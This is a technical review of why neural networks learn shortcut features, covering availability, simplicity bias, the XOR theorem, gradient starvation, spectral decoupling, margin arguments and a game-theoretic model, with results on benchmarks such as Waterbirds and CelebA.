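The theorem establishes which feature has more influence but gives little information about how much more. The difference between the features first appears in the ninth derivative of the sensitivity measure. The proof also assumes that examples lie very close to their class averages. Lim and colleagues object to that assumption because, with so little spread, how common each cluster is doesn't affect the final linear model. When they allowed realistic spread, more common clusters had more influence even in a linear network.

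Hermann and colleagues then trained an image classifier, ResNet-18, on pictures of a circle and a square whose colours carried the two features. It relied more on the shape that covered more pixels. When the shortcut shape was four times as large, the classifier relied more on the shortcut even if it was less predictive. They also trained ResNet-18 on Waterbirds, keeping the bird's predictivity at 0.99 and varying that of the background. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on birds against the wrong background fell much faster than it would for the best possible classifier. They found a similar result with photographs of celebrities, using "attractive" as the label and smiling as the shortcut.

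Lim and colleagues measured availability in real networks by how closely a set of labels aligns with the kernel's leading eigenvectors. In a pretrained ResNet-18, shortcut labels scored higher than the true labels on both Waterbirds and the celebrity photographs. This evidence is weakened by the fact that they had chosen the shortcut labels by inspecting the network's predictions on test images. In a more controlled test on MNIST digits, the shortcut was a patch in one corner, and enlarging it from 1 × 1 to 7 × 7 pixels raised its availability.

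### Features that require a simpler function

A shortcut can also get ahead when it accounts for no more of the input's variance than other features do. In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) used inputs whose coordinates are each +1 or −1 and have equal variance. In one version, the core feature is a parity, the product of a fixed set of coordinates, and the shortcut is a parity of a smaller set. Knowing all but one of the coordinates in a parity gives no information about its value. The time needed to learn a parity grows exponentially with its degree, the number of coordinates it multiplies.

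This measures a function's complexity by how hard it is to learn. Earlier studies measured complexity in other ways. According to Qiu and colleagues, *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measured it by the number of straight segments a boundary needs to separate the classes perfectly. That work helped establish that networks tend to prefer features with a simple boundary. With the parity data, researchers can also control both the shortcut's complexity and how often it agrees with the label.

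For a two-layer ReLU network at the start of training, Qiu and colleagues derive how strongly the gradient favours the coordinates of each parity. Ignoring constants, the ratio is

shortcut signal / core signal ≈ (2q − 1) × n^((core degree − shortcut degree)/2)

where n is the number of input coordinates and q is again the shortcut's agreement with the label. With 100 coordinates, a shortcut two degrees simpler has a starting advantage of roughly 100, which 90% agreement reduces to 80. In their experiments, a network trained with a shortcut of degree 4, a core feature of degree 10 and 90% agreement first came to follow the shortcut completely. It learned the core feature only later.

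The kernel argument also explains this advantage. If the inputs consist of d independent coordinates of ±1, scaled to length 1, the approximate kernel from Li and colleagues has an eigenvalue of 1/(2d) for each single coordinate and 3/(2πd²) for each product of two coordinates. With d = 100, the network would learn a rule based on one coordinate about 105 times faster than one based on a product of two. Principal components can't explain this difference, because such data vary equally in every direction.

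A fixed kernel doesn't capture how the network's features change during training. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) studies networks that start with very small weights. It defines a function as simple if a network can express it with few hidden units, such as neurons or attention heads. Training in these networks can pass through a series of plateaus. A wide network behaves as though it had one hidden unit on the first plateau, two on the second, and so on.

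In the linear case, weights grow exponentially along each direction that connects inputs to targets, at a rate set by the strength of that connection. If the weights start at about 0.001 and the second direction is half as strong as the first, the second is still at about 0.03 when the first reaches about 1. At that point, the network has learned the first direction and almost nothing of the second. Zhang and colleagues did not set out to study shortcuts. The plateaus also depend on the data and the starting weights, and the same architectures can learn smoothly with a different initialisation.

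### The XOR theorem

Qiu and colleagues analyse separate stages of training under assumptions about how each stage begins. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyses the training of a nonlinear network from its random starting weights to its final accuracy.

Each input has d coordinates of ±1. The label is −x₁x₂, which is +1 if the first two coordinates differ and −1 if they match. This exclusive-or (XOR) function is the core feature, and neither coordinate predicts the label on its own. The third coordinate, x₃, is the shortcut, and it equals the label in all but a share c of the examples. The remaining coordinates are noise. All coordinates have the same variance and are uncorrelated, so the shortcut's advantage over the core feature comes from its simplicity. Two ReLU neurons can compute x₃, while the smallest optimal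 network for XOR has four.

The network has two layers, trained together with the logistic loss on a fresh mini-batch at every step. Each neuron begins with input weights of total length θ, spread in a random direction, and an output weight of +θ or −θ. The proof divides training into three phases:

| Phase | Number of steps, up to a constant | If the constants are 1* | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
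| Ia | √(log d / d) / η | 4 | Each neuron's weight on the shortcut takes the same sign as its output weight |
| Ib | log log d / η | 31 | The shortcut weights grow exponentially and come to determine the predictions |
| II | (log d / log log d + log(1/θ)) / η | 152 | The shortcut weights grow more slowly and the XOR weights remain small |

*These figures assume d = 100, η = 0.05 and θ = 0.01. They only indicate relative lengths because the theorem does not specify the constants.

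At the start, the shortcut (the third coordinate) correlates with the label, so the gradient on each neuron's shortcut weight has a term proportional to the neuron's output weight. Once the signs of these two weights match, each step increases the shortcut weight by roughly η times the sum of its current size and θ. The XOR weights can grow at a similar percentage rate, but the fixed part of their increase is smaller than the shortcut's ηθ by a factor of about √d. This is because no single XOR coordinate correlates with the label on its own, and a random starting direction has only a small component along the XOR feature. During phase I, the shortcut gets ahead because its fixed increase is larger, not because it slows the growth of the XOR weights.

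By the end of phase Ib, the network depends entirely on the shortcut, and with high probability its prediction for a new input has the same sign as x₃. When d is large, reaching this point takes only a small part of the training run.

In phase II the margins of the two groups are nearly equal and opposite, at +γ and −γ. The growth rate of the shortcut weight is then proportional to

(1 − c)/(1 + exp(γ)) − c/(1 + exp(−γ))

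The first term is the push from the majority, which weakens as the network fits those examples. The second is the opposing push from the minority. Both groups push the network towards XOR, but the majority's error terms are now small and the minority has too few examples to compensate. The rise in γ therefore also suppresses the growth of the XOR weights, a form of gradient starvation.

At the end of this phase, accuracy approaches 100% on the majority and 0% on the minority as d increases. Margalit Glasgow had earlier proved that the same kind of network learns XOR in about log d / η steps when there is no shortcut. LaBonte and Muthukumar show that the shortcut still dominates after a comparable number of steps.

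This result requires the share of conflicting examples, c, to be much smaller than 1/log d, so c must shrink to zero as the inputs get larger. The phase I analysis holds for any fixed c below one half. For a dataset with 10% conflicting examples, like the coloured digits, the theory therefore supports the shortcut's early lead but not its continued dominance. With c fixed at 0.1, the two pushes in phase II balance at a margin of log(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2, and the shortcut weight stops growing. In simulations with larger values of c, several neurons learned the XOR feature after about 500 steps.

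The theorem also requires a batch much larger than d log⁶(d)/θ², which would be about ten billion examples at the settings in the table. The simulations showed the same phases with batches of 5,000 and only ten neurons, so the behaviour seems to extend well beyond the conditions of the proof.

### When the shortcut does not lead

If the shortcut and the core feature are equally complex parities, the factor in Qiu and colleagues' formula that is a power of n equals 1, leaving only 2q − 1. A shortcut that agrees with the label 90% of the time then starts with 80% of the core feature's signal, so it begins behind. This fits their experiments, in which increasing the agreement had little effect on how long the network took to learn the core feature until the agreement reached a threshold, after which the time rose sharply. They suggest this is partly because the shortcut's initial gradient exceeds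 the core feature's only above that threshold. But a shortcut can do harm without a clear lead, since even one nearly as complex as the core feature made the network learn the core feature more slowly.

Making a shortcut less visible also weakens its advantage. On Waterbirds, Hermann and colleagues enlarged the bird, removed patches of background or turned the background grey. Each change improved accuracy on birds shown against the wrong background, even though the background remained equally predictive of the label. Changing the background's availability also affected a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, though pretraining reduced the effect.

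In other cases neither feature has a clear lead. Qiu and colleagues also tested staircase functions, where learning one product of coordinates helps the network learn the next, longer one. With a shortcut of degree 7, a core feature of degree 14 and 90% agreement between them, the network learned both at the same time. Learning both at once matters for methods that find shortcut-conflicting examples by stopping training early and collecting the network's mistakes. On the parity data, two such methods identified these minority examples well. On the staircase data and a harder set of paired images, the overlap between the inferred and true minority (their intersection divided by their union) stayed below 0.5, and giving the inferred examples more weight did not improve worst-group accuracy.

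Qiu and colleagues argue that in the benchmarks commonly used to test these methods, the shortcuts are much simpler than the core features. Such benchmarks make it seem more common than it is for the shortcut to take a clear early lead.

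## What happens to the core feature once the shortcut works?

Once the shortcut classifies most examples correctly, the error terms for those examples shrink, and so does the part of the gradient that would have trained the network to use the core feature. This effect is called gradient starvation. The network usually keeps learning the core feature, but more slowly, and may end up relying on it less than it would have without the shortcut. In the coloured digits, the network could learn as much about shape from a red 2 as from a red 7, but it learns less from the red 2 once colour alone gives that digit a large margin.

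### Frequent features and rare ones

Tachet des Combes and colleagues first derived the effect for features that differ in how common they are. In their model, every example of one class contains feature A, and a share p of them also contains feature B. Neither feature occurs in the other class, so either one identifies the class with certainty. A network with one hidden layer trains on the logistic loss until it gives every example of the class a probability of at least 1 − ε. Under some conditions on the starting weights, its probability for an input containing only B is then at most

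1/(1 + exp(−pL)), where L = log((1 − ε)/ε)

L is the margin that corresponds to the required confidence. If the network is 99.99% confident about A and one example in ten contains B, its confidence in B is at most 72%. If one example in a hundred contains B, the limit is 52%, which is hardly better than guessing.

Frequency alone is enough to produce this bound, because B's margin would grow exactly p times as fast as A's if all examples kept equal error terms throughout training. Starvation widens the gap further because B appears only in examples that also contain A, and A has already reduced the errors on those examples.

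They also brightened every dog and darkened every cat in a set of photographs. A standard network trained on these images scored 100% on test images altered in the same way and 43.2% on unaltered ones. The training images still showed the animals' shapes and whiskers, but the network did not use them successfully. Unlike the coloured digits, this training set had no examples that conflicted with the shortcut, so relying on brightness never caused errors during training.

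### A definition of starvation

In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki and colleagues replaced frequency with a more general measure of a feature's strength. They studied a linearised network, whose tangent features keep their initial values throughout training. They stacked these features into a matrix with one row per example, multiplied each row by the example's label, and used the singular value decomposition to split the matrix into three factors, U S Vᵀ.

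Each row of Vᵀ is a feature, meaning a direction in weight space perpendicular to the other features. The corresponding entry s_j of S is the feature's strength, and U_ij measures how much of feature j is present in example i. The network's response to feature j is a weighted sum of the margins m_i:

z_j = Σ_i U_ij m_i

Feature i starves feature j if strengthening i lowers the final response to j. In symbols, dz_j*/d(s_i²) < 0, where the asterisk marks the value at the end of training.

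The features produced by the decomposition may not match anything a person would recognise. For example, the strongest feature in the two-weight model mixes the shortcut with some of the core feature. The theory therefore applies to colour and shape only to the extent that the decomposition separates them.

### How cross-entropy couples the features

Cross-entropy is the general name for the loss that, with two classes, is the logistic loss. Pezeshki and colleagues add weight decay, a penalty of (λ/2)‖w‖² that keeps the weights w small. Their analysis gives each example a variable α_i, which at the end of training equals the size of its error term, 1/(1 + exp(m_i)). The final weights are

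w* = (1/λ) Σ_i α_i y_i t_i

Each example contributes its tangent feature in proportion to the error it still has. The margins follow from the weights:

m_i = (1/λ) Σ_j α_j (y_i t_i · y_j t_j)

When two examples share a strong feature, the dot product is large and positive, so each raises the other's margin. A larger margin means a smaller α, which reduces the example's contribution along all its features, so the strong feature holds back the weak ones. The proof for the XOR model shows a similar suppression in a network whose features change during training.

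Their theorem covers a linearised network trained on two classes with cross-entropy and weight decay. The network has two features of unequal strength, with a small coupling δ between them. Under these assumptions, strengthening the stronger feature always lowers the final response to the weaker one. The proof keeps only first-order terms in δ and replaces log(1 − α) with −α, an approximation that is accurate when the network fits its examples well.

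Weak coupling is a demanding assumption. It means that each feature belongs almost entirely to one example, whereas 9,000 of the coloured digits follow the same colour rule. Pezeshki and colleagues argue that the reasoning extends to larger groups, but the theorem does not prove this. They did simulate a more strongly coupled case, with two examples that contain the two features in proportions of 0.8 and 0.6. Solving the equations for this case with λ = 1 gives the following final responses, alongside those for squared error:

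| Strength of feature 1 (feature 2 stays at 2) | Cross-entropy: feature 1 | Cross-entropy: feature 2 | Squared error: feature 1 | Squared error: feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.46 | 0.21 | 1.12 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 2.76 | 0.19 | 1.32 | 0.16 |
| 6 | 3.62 | 0.16 | 1.36 | 0.16 |

With cross-entropy, tripling the strength of feature 1 cuts the response to feature 2 by a quarter. With squared error, feature 2 is unaffected.

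### Does squared error avoid the problem?

In the kernel account of squared error, each pattern of error shrinks independently of the others, so by the definition above no feature starves another. Pezeshki and colleagues conjecture that this is why some classifiers trained with squared error have proved more robust. They see choosing the target values as the difficulty in using squared error for classification, since some cats look more like a typical cat than others.

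However, squared error does not prevent shortcut learning. In the two-weight model, training with squared error also moves the weights first along the direction dominated by the shortcut, and LaBonte and Muthukumar cite an earlier analysis in which networks trained with squared error learned shortcuts early. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves that regularised linear regression involves a trade-off between avoiding the shortcut and minimising test loss. When the test data resemble the training data, some reliance on the shortcut can improve predictions, so a network can rely on a shortcut even without gradient starvation.

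Some authors use "starvation" more loosely. *Syntax vs. Semantics* (2026) studies transformers, the architecture behind most language models. It approximates the loss by a quadratic function that curves much more steeply along syntactic directions than semantic ones. If the weights start equally far from their best values in every direction, the initial gradient points mostly along the syntactic directions. But in a quadratic loss, progress along one of these directions doesn't change the gradient along another. The approximation describes unequal learning speeds, which can occur without starvation in the sense defined above.

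*Beyond the Aggregation Dilemma* (2026) comes closer to observing the mechanism. It tracks gradients in a model that combines several types of data, with images as the weaker source. With a single shared loss, the gradient reaching the image component rose briefly and then collapsed because, according to the paper, the dominant source had already removed most of the shared error. Adding a separate loss kept the image component learning.

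### Penalising outputs instead of weights

Pezeshki and colleagues proposed a remedy called spectral decoupling. It replaces weight decay with a penalty on the network's outputs:

loss = Σ_i log(1 + exp(−m_i)) + (λ/2) Σ_i f(x_i)²

In the linearised network, the new penalty equals (λ/2)‖S Vᵀ w‖², so it restrains each direction in proportion to the square of its strength. With weight decay, the vector of margins was (1/λ) U S² Uᵀ α. The new penalty introduces a factor of S⁻², which cancels S²:

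m = (1/λ) U S² S⁻² Uᵀ α = α/λ

Each example's margin now depends only on its own α. This step does not require weak coupling.

The result also follows directly from the loss. Because y is +1 or −1, f(x)² equals m², and the loss is a sum of separate terms, one for each margin. Every term has its minimum at the same margin, which solves m(1 + exp(m)) = 1/λ and is about 3.36 for λ = 0.01. In the two-weight model, both groups can have this margin only if the shortcut weight is zero, so the penalty removes the shortcut completely.

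Spectral decoupling helps the weak feature by limiting the strong one. For the two examples in the table, it gives responses of 0.56 and 0.08 with λ = 1, whatever the strength of feature 1. Both responses are smaller than under weight decay, but their ratio stays at 7 to 1, while under weight decay it rises to 23 to 1.

The cancellation is exact only if the network has enough features to fit any combination of margins on the training examples. A network that flexible can also memorise its examples, and equal margins on the training set don't determine how it classifies new inputs. If the network is linearised and its outputs all start at zero, gradient descent with spectral decoupling reaches the smallest weights that produce equal margins. Training with squared error and no weight decay would reach the same weights up to scale, so the two methods make the same predictions in this setting.

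### Tests on coloured digits and celebrity photographs

Pezeshki and colleagues tested the penalty on the original Colored MNIST, which has noisy labels. They combined its two training sets and tested on images where colour matches the label only 10% of the time.

| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 91.1% | 23.7% |
| Spectral decoupling | 70.0% | 68.4% |
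| Invariant risk minimisation | 70.5% | 67.1% |
| Risk extrapolation | 71.5% | 68.7% |
| Ordinary cross-entropy, greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

Invariant risk minimisation and risk extrapolation identify stable cues by comparing the two training sets. Spectral decoupling did about as well without information about which set each image came from.

The penalised network had still learned colour. Pezeshki and colleagues tested trained networks on coloured digits and on blank images with only the misleading colour. On the blank images, the ordinary and penalised networks both scored 9.4%, so both followed colour. But the penalised network's predictions were less certain, with an entropy of 0.41, compared with 0.00 (complete certainty) for the ordinary network. Shape could therefore override colour in the penalised network on coloured digits, where it scored 67.2% and the ordinary network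 scored 23.9%. A network trained with invariant risk minimisation scored 49.6% on the blank images, which suggests that it did not use colour.

In the combined training data, colour matches the label in about 85% of images and shape in 75%. A classifier that weighted both by their reliability would follow colour whenever the two disagreed and would score about 10% on the test. The penalised network scores 68.4%, so it has not only learned the starved feature, shape, but must also give it more weight than the training data justify.

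The experimenters also tuned every method on the test environment, where the colours are reversed. They acknowledge that this is usually impossible and present the result as evidence that the penalty can influence which features a network learns. In the best setting, the penalty began at step 450, when ordinary overfitting started. They suggest that this timing might offer a way to tune the method without data from the test environment.

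The second test of spectral decoupling was to classify hair as blond or dark in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. Gender is the shortcut, and blond men make up only 0.85% of the training images. Spectral decoupling raised a ResNet-50's worst-group accuracy from 40.35% to 83.24%, while average accuracy fell from 94.61% to 91.64%. Group DRO, a method that uses group labels in training, reached a worst-group accuracy of 87.78%.

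For CelebA they used a variant that penalises the distance between an output and a target value. Each class has its own target and penalty strength, which gives four settings to tune. They chose the values with the best worst-group performance, so the method needed group labels for tuning, though not for computing its loss.

The penalty also improved robustness to adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, accuracy under attack rose from 30.1% to 67.7%, while accuracy on unaltered images stayed at about 93%.

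### Cross-entropy's preference for large margins

Starvation explains why the network stops learning about shape from consistent examples, but not why it fails to learn about shape from the conflicting ones, whose errors remain large until the network fits them. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation based on where training ends.

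If a linear model can classify every training example correctly, larger weights can always reduce the cross-entropy loss further. The weights therefore keep growing, and their direction approaches that of the max-margin classifier, which has the smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1. Whether this classifier relies on the shortcut depends on whether using the shortcut allows smaller weights than using the core feature alone.

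In the data that Puli and colleagues analyse, the core feature has size 1 and always matches the label. The shortcut has size B and usually matches it, and the remaining coordinates, roughly d of them, are random noise. Using the core feature alone takes a weight of 1, whose square is 1. The alternative is to put a weight of 1/B on the shortcut, which gives consistent examples a margin of 1 and conflicting examples a margin of −1. The model must then use the noise to add 2 to the margin of each of the k conflicting examples. If we ignore chance overlaps between noise vectors, the sum of the squared weights is about

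1/B² + 4k/d

With B = 10, k = 100 and d = 800, this is 0.51, so combining the shortcut with memorisation takes smaller weights than using the core feature. The two-weight model can't memorise because it has no noise coordinates.

Puli and colleagues prove that the max-margin classifier depends more on the shortcut than on the core feature when conflicting examples are few enough, the shortcut is large enough and there are enough noise coordinates. They also trained a linear model on 1,000 examples with 300 coordinates, B = 10 and 90% agreement between shortcut and label. Training loss fell to about one billionth, but accuracy with the shortcut reversed stayed below 50% even after 50,000 passes through the data. On new examples, the model classified about 90% of the consistent ones correctly and about 30% of the conflicting ones. The model had fewer weights than training examples, so the failure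 does not require an oversized network. In a similar experiment with 800 coordinates, weight decay raised accuracy to about 50% at best, and stronger weight decay made it worse.

This analysis also suggests a different reason why spectral decoupling works. A classifier that uses only the core feature gives every example the same margin, while one that relies on the shortcut gives larger margins to examples where the shortcut agrees with the label than to examples where it conflicts. Spectral decoupling penalises large outputs, which pushes the margins together. When there are fewer weights than examples, the only linear classifier with equal margins is the one that uses the core feature alone. Spectral decoupling reached 100% accuracy on the reversed data, as did other losses designed to stop margins from growing.

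Puli and colleagues point out that their data violate the weak-coupling assumption of the starvation theorem. Two examples with the same label and shortcut value have an average dot product of 101, far from the near-zero value the theorem needs. The derivation of the penalty does not use that assumption, so the violation does not affect it. But the cancellation is not exact here either, because 300 features can't give 1,000 examples arbitrary margins. Equal margins explain why the penalty works in this case without requiring the features to be decoupled.

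On standard benchmarks, they tuned both methods in two ways, either by worst-group accuracy, which requires group labels, or by average accuracy across classes, which does not. CivilComments, the third dataset in the table, asks whether an online comment is toxic, with mentions of demographic groups as the shortcut. The figures are worst-group accuracies, averaged over two runs:

| Method and tuning | CelebA | Waterbirds | CivilComments |
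|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with group labels | 72.8% | 70.8% | 60.1% |
| Spectral decoupling, with group labels | 81.4% | 80.5% | 69.9% |
| Ordinary, without group labels | 57.5% | 69.1% | 60.7% |
| Spectral decoupling, without group labels | 70.3% | 78.7% | 67.8% |

The penalty helps in every case, by 7 to 13 points. But on CelebA, ordinary training with well-chosen settings reached 72.8%, compared with 40.35% in the original experiment. This suggests that poor tuning of the baseline could account for about three quarters of the original 43-point gain, although the two experiments differ in other details. Puli and colleagues found that changing the learning rate and weight decay shifted worst-group accuracy under ordinary training by more than 20 points. They think large values of both keep margins from growing, which has an effect similar to the penalty's.

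### Where the penalty fails

Evaluations in medical imaging gave mixed results. In *Spectral decoupling for training transferable neural networks in medical imaging*, Pohjonen, Stürenberg and colleagues (2021) planted a shortcut in images of prostate tissue by cutting small squares out of 25% of the benign training images and 2.5% of the cancerous ones. In the test set, all the cancerous images had cutouts and none of the benign ones did. The simple penalty brought no improvement. The variant with four settings raised accuracy from 75.2% to 83.7%, but only after extensive tuning on the test set, and small changes to the settings removed much of the gain.

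The simple penalty improved accuracy by 9.5 points on prostate images from another hospital. Pohjonen and colleagues attribute part of this gain to the networks being less sensitive to differences in tissue staining. They also trained networks to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays, adding a large set of negative X-rays from one medical centre so that recognising the source became an easy shortcut. Performance on outside data fell by almost the same amount with the penalty as without it, so they concluded that the penalty had not prevented shortcut learning in this case.

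A shortcut that matches the label in every training example is a harder test. In *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021) made collages of four images, each from a different dataset and each sufficient to predict the label. Networks trained with common regularisers, including spectral decoupling, used only the handwritten digit and stayed at chance when tested on any of the other three images. The margin account would predict this, because a digit that always matches the label can give every example the same margin. Equalising margins then creates no pressure to use the other images.

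*Continual Feature Selection* (2022) reports a more favourable result. Its networks learned a series of tasks while replaying stored examples from earlier ones. When the shortcut matched the label perfectly, adding spectral decoupling greatly improved performance. According to the paper, its simple remedies would probably not work as well with more complex shortcuts. Given this result and the collage experiment, it is unclear when the penalty can make a network learn a second feature that its training data do not require.

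### Slow learning, absence and overfitting

A starved feature may still be present in the network. In the model with features A and B, the response to B keeps growing throughout training, and in the two-example table, the response to feature 2 falls but doesn't reach zero. Low accuracy on conflicting examples shows that the shortcut outweighs the core feature in the output. But the hidden layers may still compute the core feature, and if so, retraining only the last layer could be enough to use it.

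Starvation can also be useful. Tachet des Combes and colleagues suggest that it helps explain why networks generalise well, because a network that concentrates on frequent features ignores the peculiarities of individual examples. But it also neglects rare, informative features, which matters if these later appear without the frequent ones. Pezeshki and colleagues expect starvation to limit overfitting when the dominant features are as reliable in the test data as in training.

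They illustrate the harmful case with a chess book that marks the best move in every position with a red arrow. A network can fit the book perfectly by following the arrows, which leaves little training signal for learning chess. In their view, learning to follow the arrows is harmless in itself, and the network fails only by not learning chess as well. But a network that had learned both would still need to favor chess when the two disagreed, and they never disagree in the book because its arrows are always right.

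## How does the game-theoretic account explain the shortcut's advantage?

Gradient starvation explains why a network learns little about shape from a digit it can already classify by colour. Li and colleagues study which feature the network ends up relying on when each example changes weights that the other examples also depend on. In their model, full-batch training leads the network to rely on the shortcut, because steps that train the shortcut set back the examples that rely on the core feature, while steps that train the core feature help all examples. Training in small random batches leads it to rely on the core feature instead. Both results rest on strong assumptions, some of which are hard to reconcile with how gradients work.

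### Examples as players

Evolutionary game theory studies populations in which more successful strategies become more common. The players don't need to reason, so the theory can describe animals or genes as well as people. In the version by Li and colleagues, the players are training examples and their strategies are tangent features. An example's "strategy" only describes which weights its output currently depends on, and the example doesn't choose it.

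An example can have a core strategy, in which its tangent feature points mainly along the weights of the core subnetwork, or a shortcut strategy, in which its tangent feature points mainly along the weights of the shortcut subnetwork. A red 2 could have either, because its colour and shape both predict the right label.

The model tracks how much training each subnetwork has received. The length of each update is added to w₁ if it changes the core subnetwork and to w₂ if it changes the shortcut subnetwork. A third quantity, γ, lies between 0 and 1 and measures interference, which is how strongly training one subnetwork affects examples that mainly use the other.

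Examples with large errors contribute more to the gradient, so Li and colleagues weight each example by its error. The core strategy's effective share is the total error of the core-strategy examples divided by the total error of all examples.

### The payoff matrix

An example's payoff is roughly its remaining error times the alignment between its tangent feature and the update. Li and colleagues fix the alignments in advance:

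| | Update trains the core subnetwork | Update trains the shortcut subnetwork |
|---|---|---|
| Core-strategy example | 1 | −γ |
| Shortcut-strategy example | γ | 1 |

Training the shortcut subnetwork moves the outputs for core-strategy examples away from their labels, but training the core subnetwork moves the outputs for shortcut-strategy examples towards theirs.

The outputs start near zero, and each one is the sum of the example's responses to all the training so far. If the label is +1, the output is w₁ − γw₂ for a core-strategy example and w₂ + γw₁ for a shortcut-strategy example. Subtracting these from 1 gives the remaining errors:

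a = 1 + γw₂ − w₁

d = 1 − w₂ − γw₁

Multiplying the errors by the alignments, and dropping a constant that all four entries share, gives the payoff matrix:

| | Update trains the core subnetwork | Update trains the shortcut subnetwork |
|---|---|---|
| Core-strategy example | a | b = −γa |
| Shortcut-strategy example | c = γd | d |

With γ = 0.3, w₁ = 0.1 and w₂ = 0.3, the payoffs are a = 0.99, b = −0.30, c = 0.20 and d = 0.67. A core-strategy example gains the most when training favours its own subnetwork but loses when training favours the other one, whereas a shortcut-strategy example gains in both cases.

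These signs only partly fit the coloured digits. Strengthening the colour rule hurts a red 7, and learning shapes helps a red 2. But a red 2 can also have the core strategy, and it is unclear why strengthening the colour rule should then hurt it, since its colour gives the right answer. Li and colleagues require the tangent features of the two strategies to be perpendicular, which forces the cross-effects to have opposite signs but does not determine which is negative.

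### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

Suppose the core strategy has an effective share x. In full-batch training every example responds to the same average update, so the expected payoffs are

core strategy: a × (x − γ(1 − x))

shortcut strategy: d × (1 − x + γx)

The core strategy does better, and therefore grows, when x is above

x* = (d + γa) / ((1 + γ)a + (1 − γ)d)

Before training, a and d both equal 1 and the threshold is (1 + γ)/2. With γ = 0.3, the core strategy can grow only if it has 65% of the effective examples. If the two cross-effects had the opposite signs, it would need only 35%. The shortcut's initial advantage in the payoffs therefore comes entirely from the choice of signs. The shortcut also has an advantage if most examples start with its strategy, but the game takes that starting point from the earlier analysis of variance in the data.

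Both "everyone uses the core strategy" and "everyone uses the shortcut strategy" can be stable, because an example that deviates alone usually does worse. Game theorists compare such outcomes in two ways, which *Equilibrium Selection in Evolutionary Games with Random Matching of Players* (Miękisz, 2004) describes for the same kind of matrix. A strategy is payoff-dominant if everyone earns more when all use it than when all use the alternative. It is risk-dominant if it earns more than the alternative against a population split evenly between the two. The risk-dominant strategy is safer for a player that can't count on the others to coordinate.

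The core strategy is payoff-dominant when a > d, or equivalently when (1 + γ)w₂ > (1 − γ)w₁. This holds whenever the shortcut subnetwork has received at least as much training as the core subnetwork and w₂ is positive.

For risk dominance, set x to one half. The shortcut strategy earns more if (1 + γ)d > (1 − γ)a. Substituting the expressions for a and d and collecting terms gives

(1 − γ²)(w₂ − w₁) < 2γ(1 − w₁ − w₂)

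The left side grows with the shortcut's lead, and the right side shrinks as the two subnetworks receive more training in total. The shortcut is therefore risk-dominant early in training, while its lead is small. The table shows the effect of a growing lead for γ = 0.3 and w₁ = 0.1. The last column gives the core strategy's effective share if 10% of the examples use it, just as 10% of the coloured digits conflict with the colour rule.

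| w₂ | a | d | Effective share the core strategy needs to grow | Effective share if 10% of examples use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 63% | 11% |
| 0.3 | 0.99 | 0.67 | 55% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 1.05 | 0.47 | 46% | 20% |
| 0.7 | 1.11 | 0.27 | 37% | 31% |
| 0.8 | 1.14 | 0.17 | 32% | 43% |

The core strategy is payoff-dominant in every row. The shortcut is risk-dominant in the first two rows, but the core strategy becomes risk-dominant at a w₂ of about 0.42. So in this model, a large enough lead for the shortcut favours the core feature.

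The reason is that a payoff measures improvement, and examples that already fit well have little room to improve. Training the shortcut subnetwork reduces the error of the shortcut-strategy examples and increases the error of the core-strategy examples. The two-weight model behaves similarly: the minority's loss rises in the first step but falls by more than the majority's in the second. If the 10% in the table kept the core strategy throughout, their effective share would pass the threshold when w₂ is about 0.74, and the core strategy would then start to spread.

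The payoffs become steadily more favourable to the core strategy as the shortcut's lead grows. This seems to conflict with a remark by Li and colleagues that it is very difficult for a network to reverse course once it has learned a lot about the shortcut early on. Two other features of the model could support the remark. An all-shortcut population is stable at every value in the table, because a single example that switched to the core strategy would get a negative payoff. And w₂ can never fall, because it is defined as the sum of the lengths of past updates.

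### Why full-batch training selects the shortcut

The model adds randomness to determine which of two stable outcomes occurs. In each step, selection moves the number of effective core-strategy examples by one, towards the strategy with the higher payoff. Each example then switches strategy with a small probability ε, the mutation rate. Li and colleagues link mutation to noise in the data. A network that relies on colour must also memorise incidental details, and an example may switch if the network fails to memorise its details.

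A simple case is a population of two examples in which the core strategy has the higher payoff only if both use it. If the mutation probability ε is 0.01 and both use the shortcut, both must switch in the same step to establish the core strategy, which has a probability of 1 in 10,000. If both use the core strategy, a single switch undoes it, which has a probability of about 1 in 50. Over a long run, both examples use the shortcut 97.5% of the time and the core strategy 0.5% of the time. As ε approaches zero, the share of time in the all-shortcut state approaches 100%. Without mutation, the population would stay forever in whichever of the two states it reached first.

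An outcome is stochastically stable if the population still spends a positive share of its time there as mutations become ever rarer. The method comes from economics, where Mailath, Kandori and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, used continual mutations to narrow down which equilibria can last. Of two stable states, the one that lasts is the one that more players must leave simultaneously before the population moves to the other. When every player's payoff depends on the whole population, this is the state where everyone plays the risk-dominant strategy, because more than half of the possible population shares lead to it.

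With 100 effective examples and the 55% threshold from the second row of the table, it takes 56 simultaneous switches to leave the all-shortcut state but only 45 to leave the all-core state. Once mutations are rare enough, each tenfold cut in ε multiplies the odds in favour of the all-shortcut state by about 10¹¹.

Li and colleagues apply this argument to full-batch training in Theorem 11. They assume that w₁ + w₂ never exceeds 1 − β, for some β between 0 and 1, and that the gap between w₁ and w₂ stays below 2γβ/(1 − γ²). Then, whatever strategies the examples start with, the probability that all of them use the shortcut approaches 1 as training time goes to infinity and ε then goes to zero.

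The theorem as printed mistakenly restricts w₁ − w₂, the core's lead. The proof in the appendix restricts w₂ − w₁, the shortcut's lead, and the derivation of risk dominance supports that version. With γ = 0.3, β = 0.4, w₁ = 0.1 and w₂ = 0.5, the printed conditions all hold, but the core strategy needs only 46% of the effective examples, so the same argument would select it. The proof's last lines also give the all-core state as the outcome, although the earlier steps all lead to the all-shortcut state.

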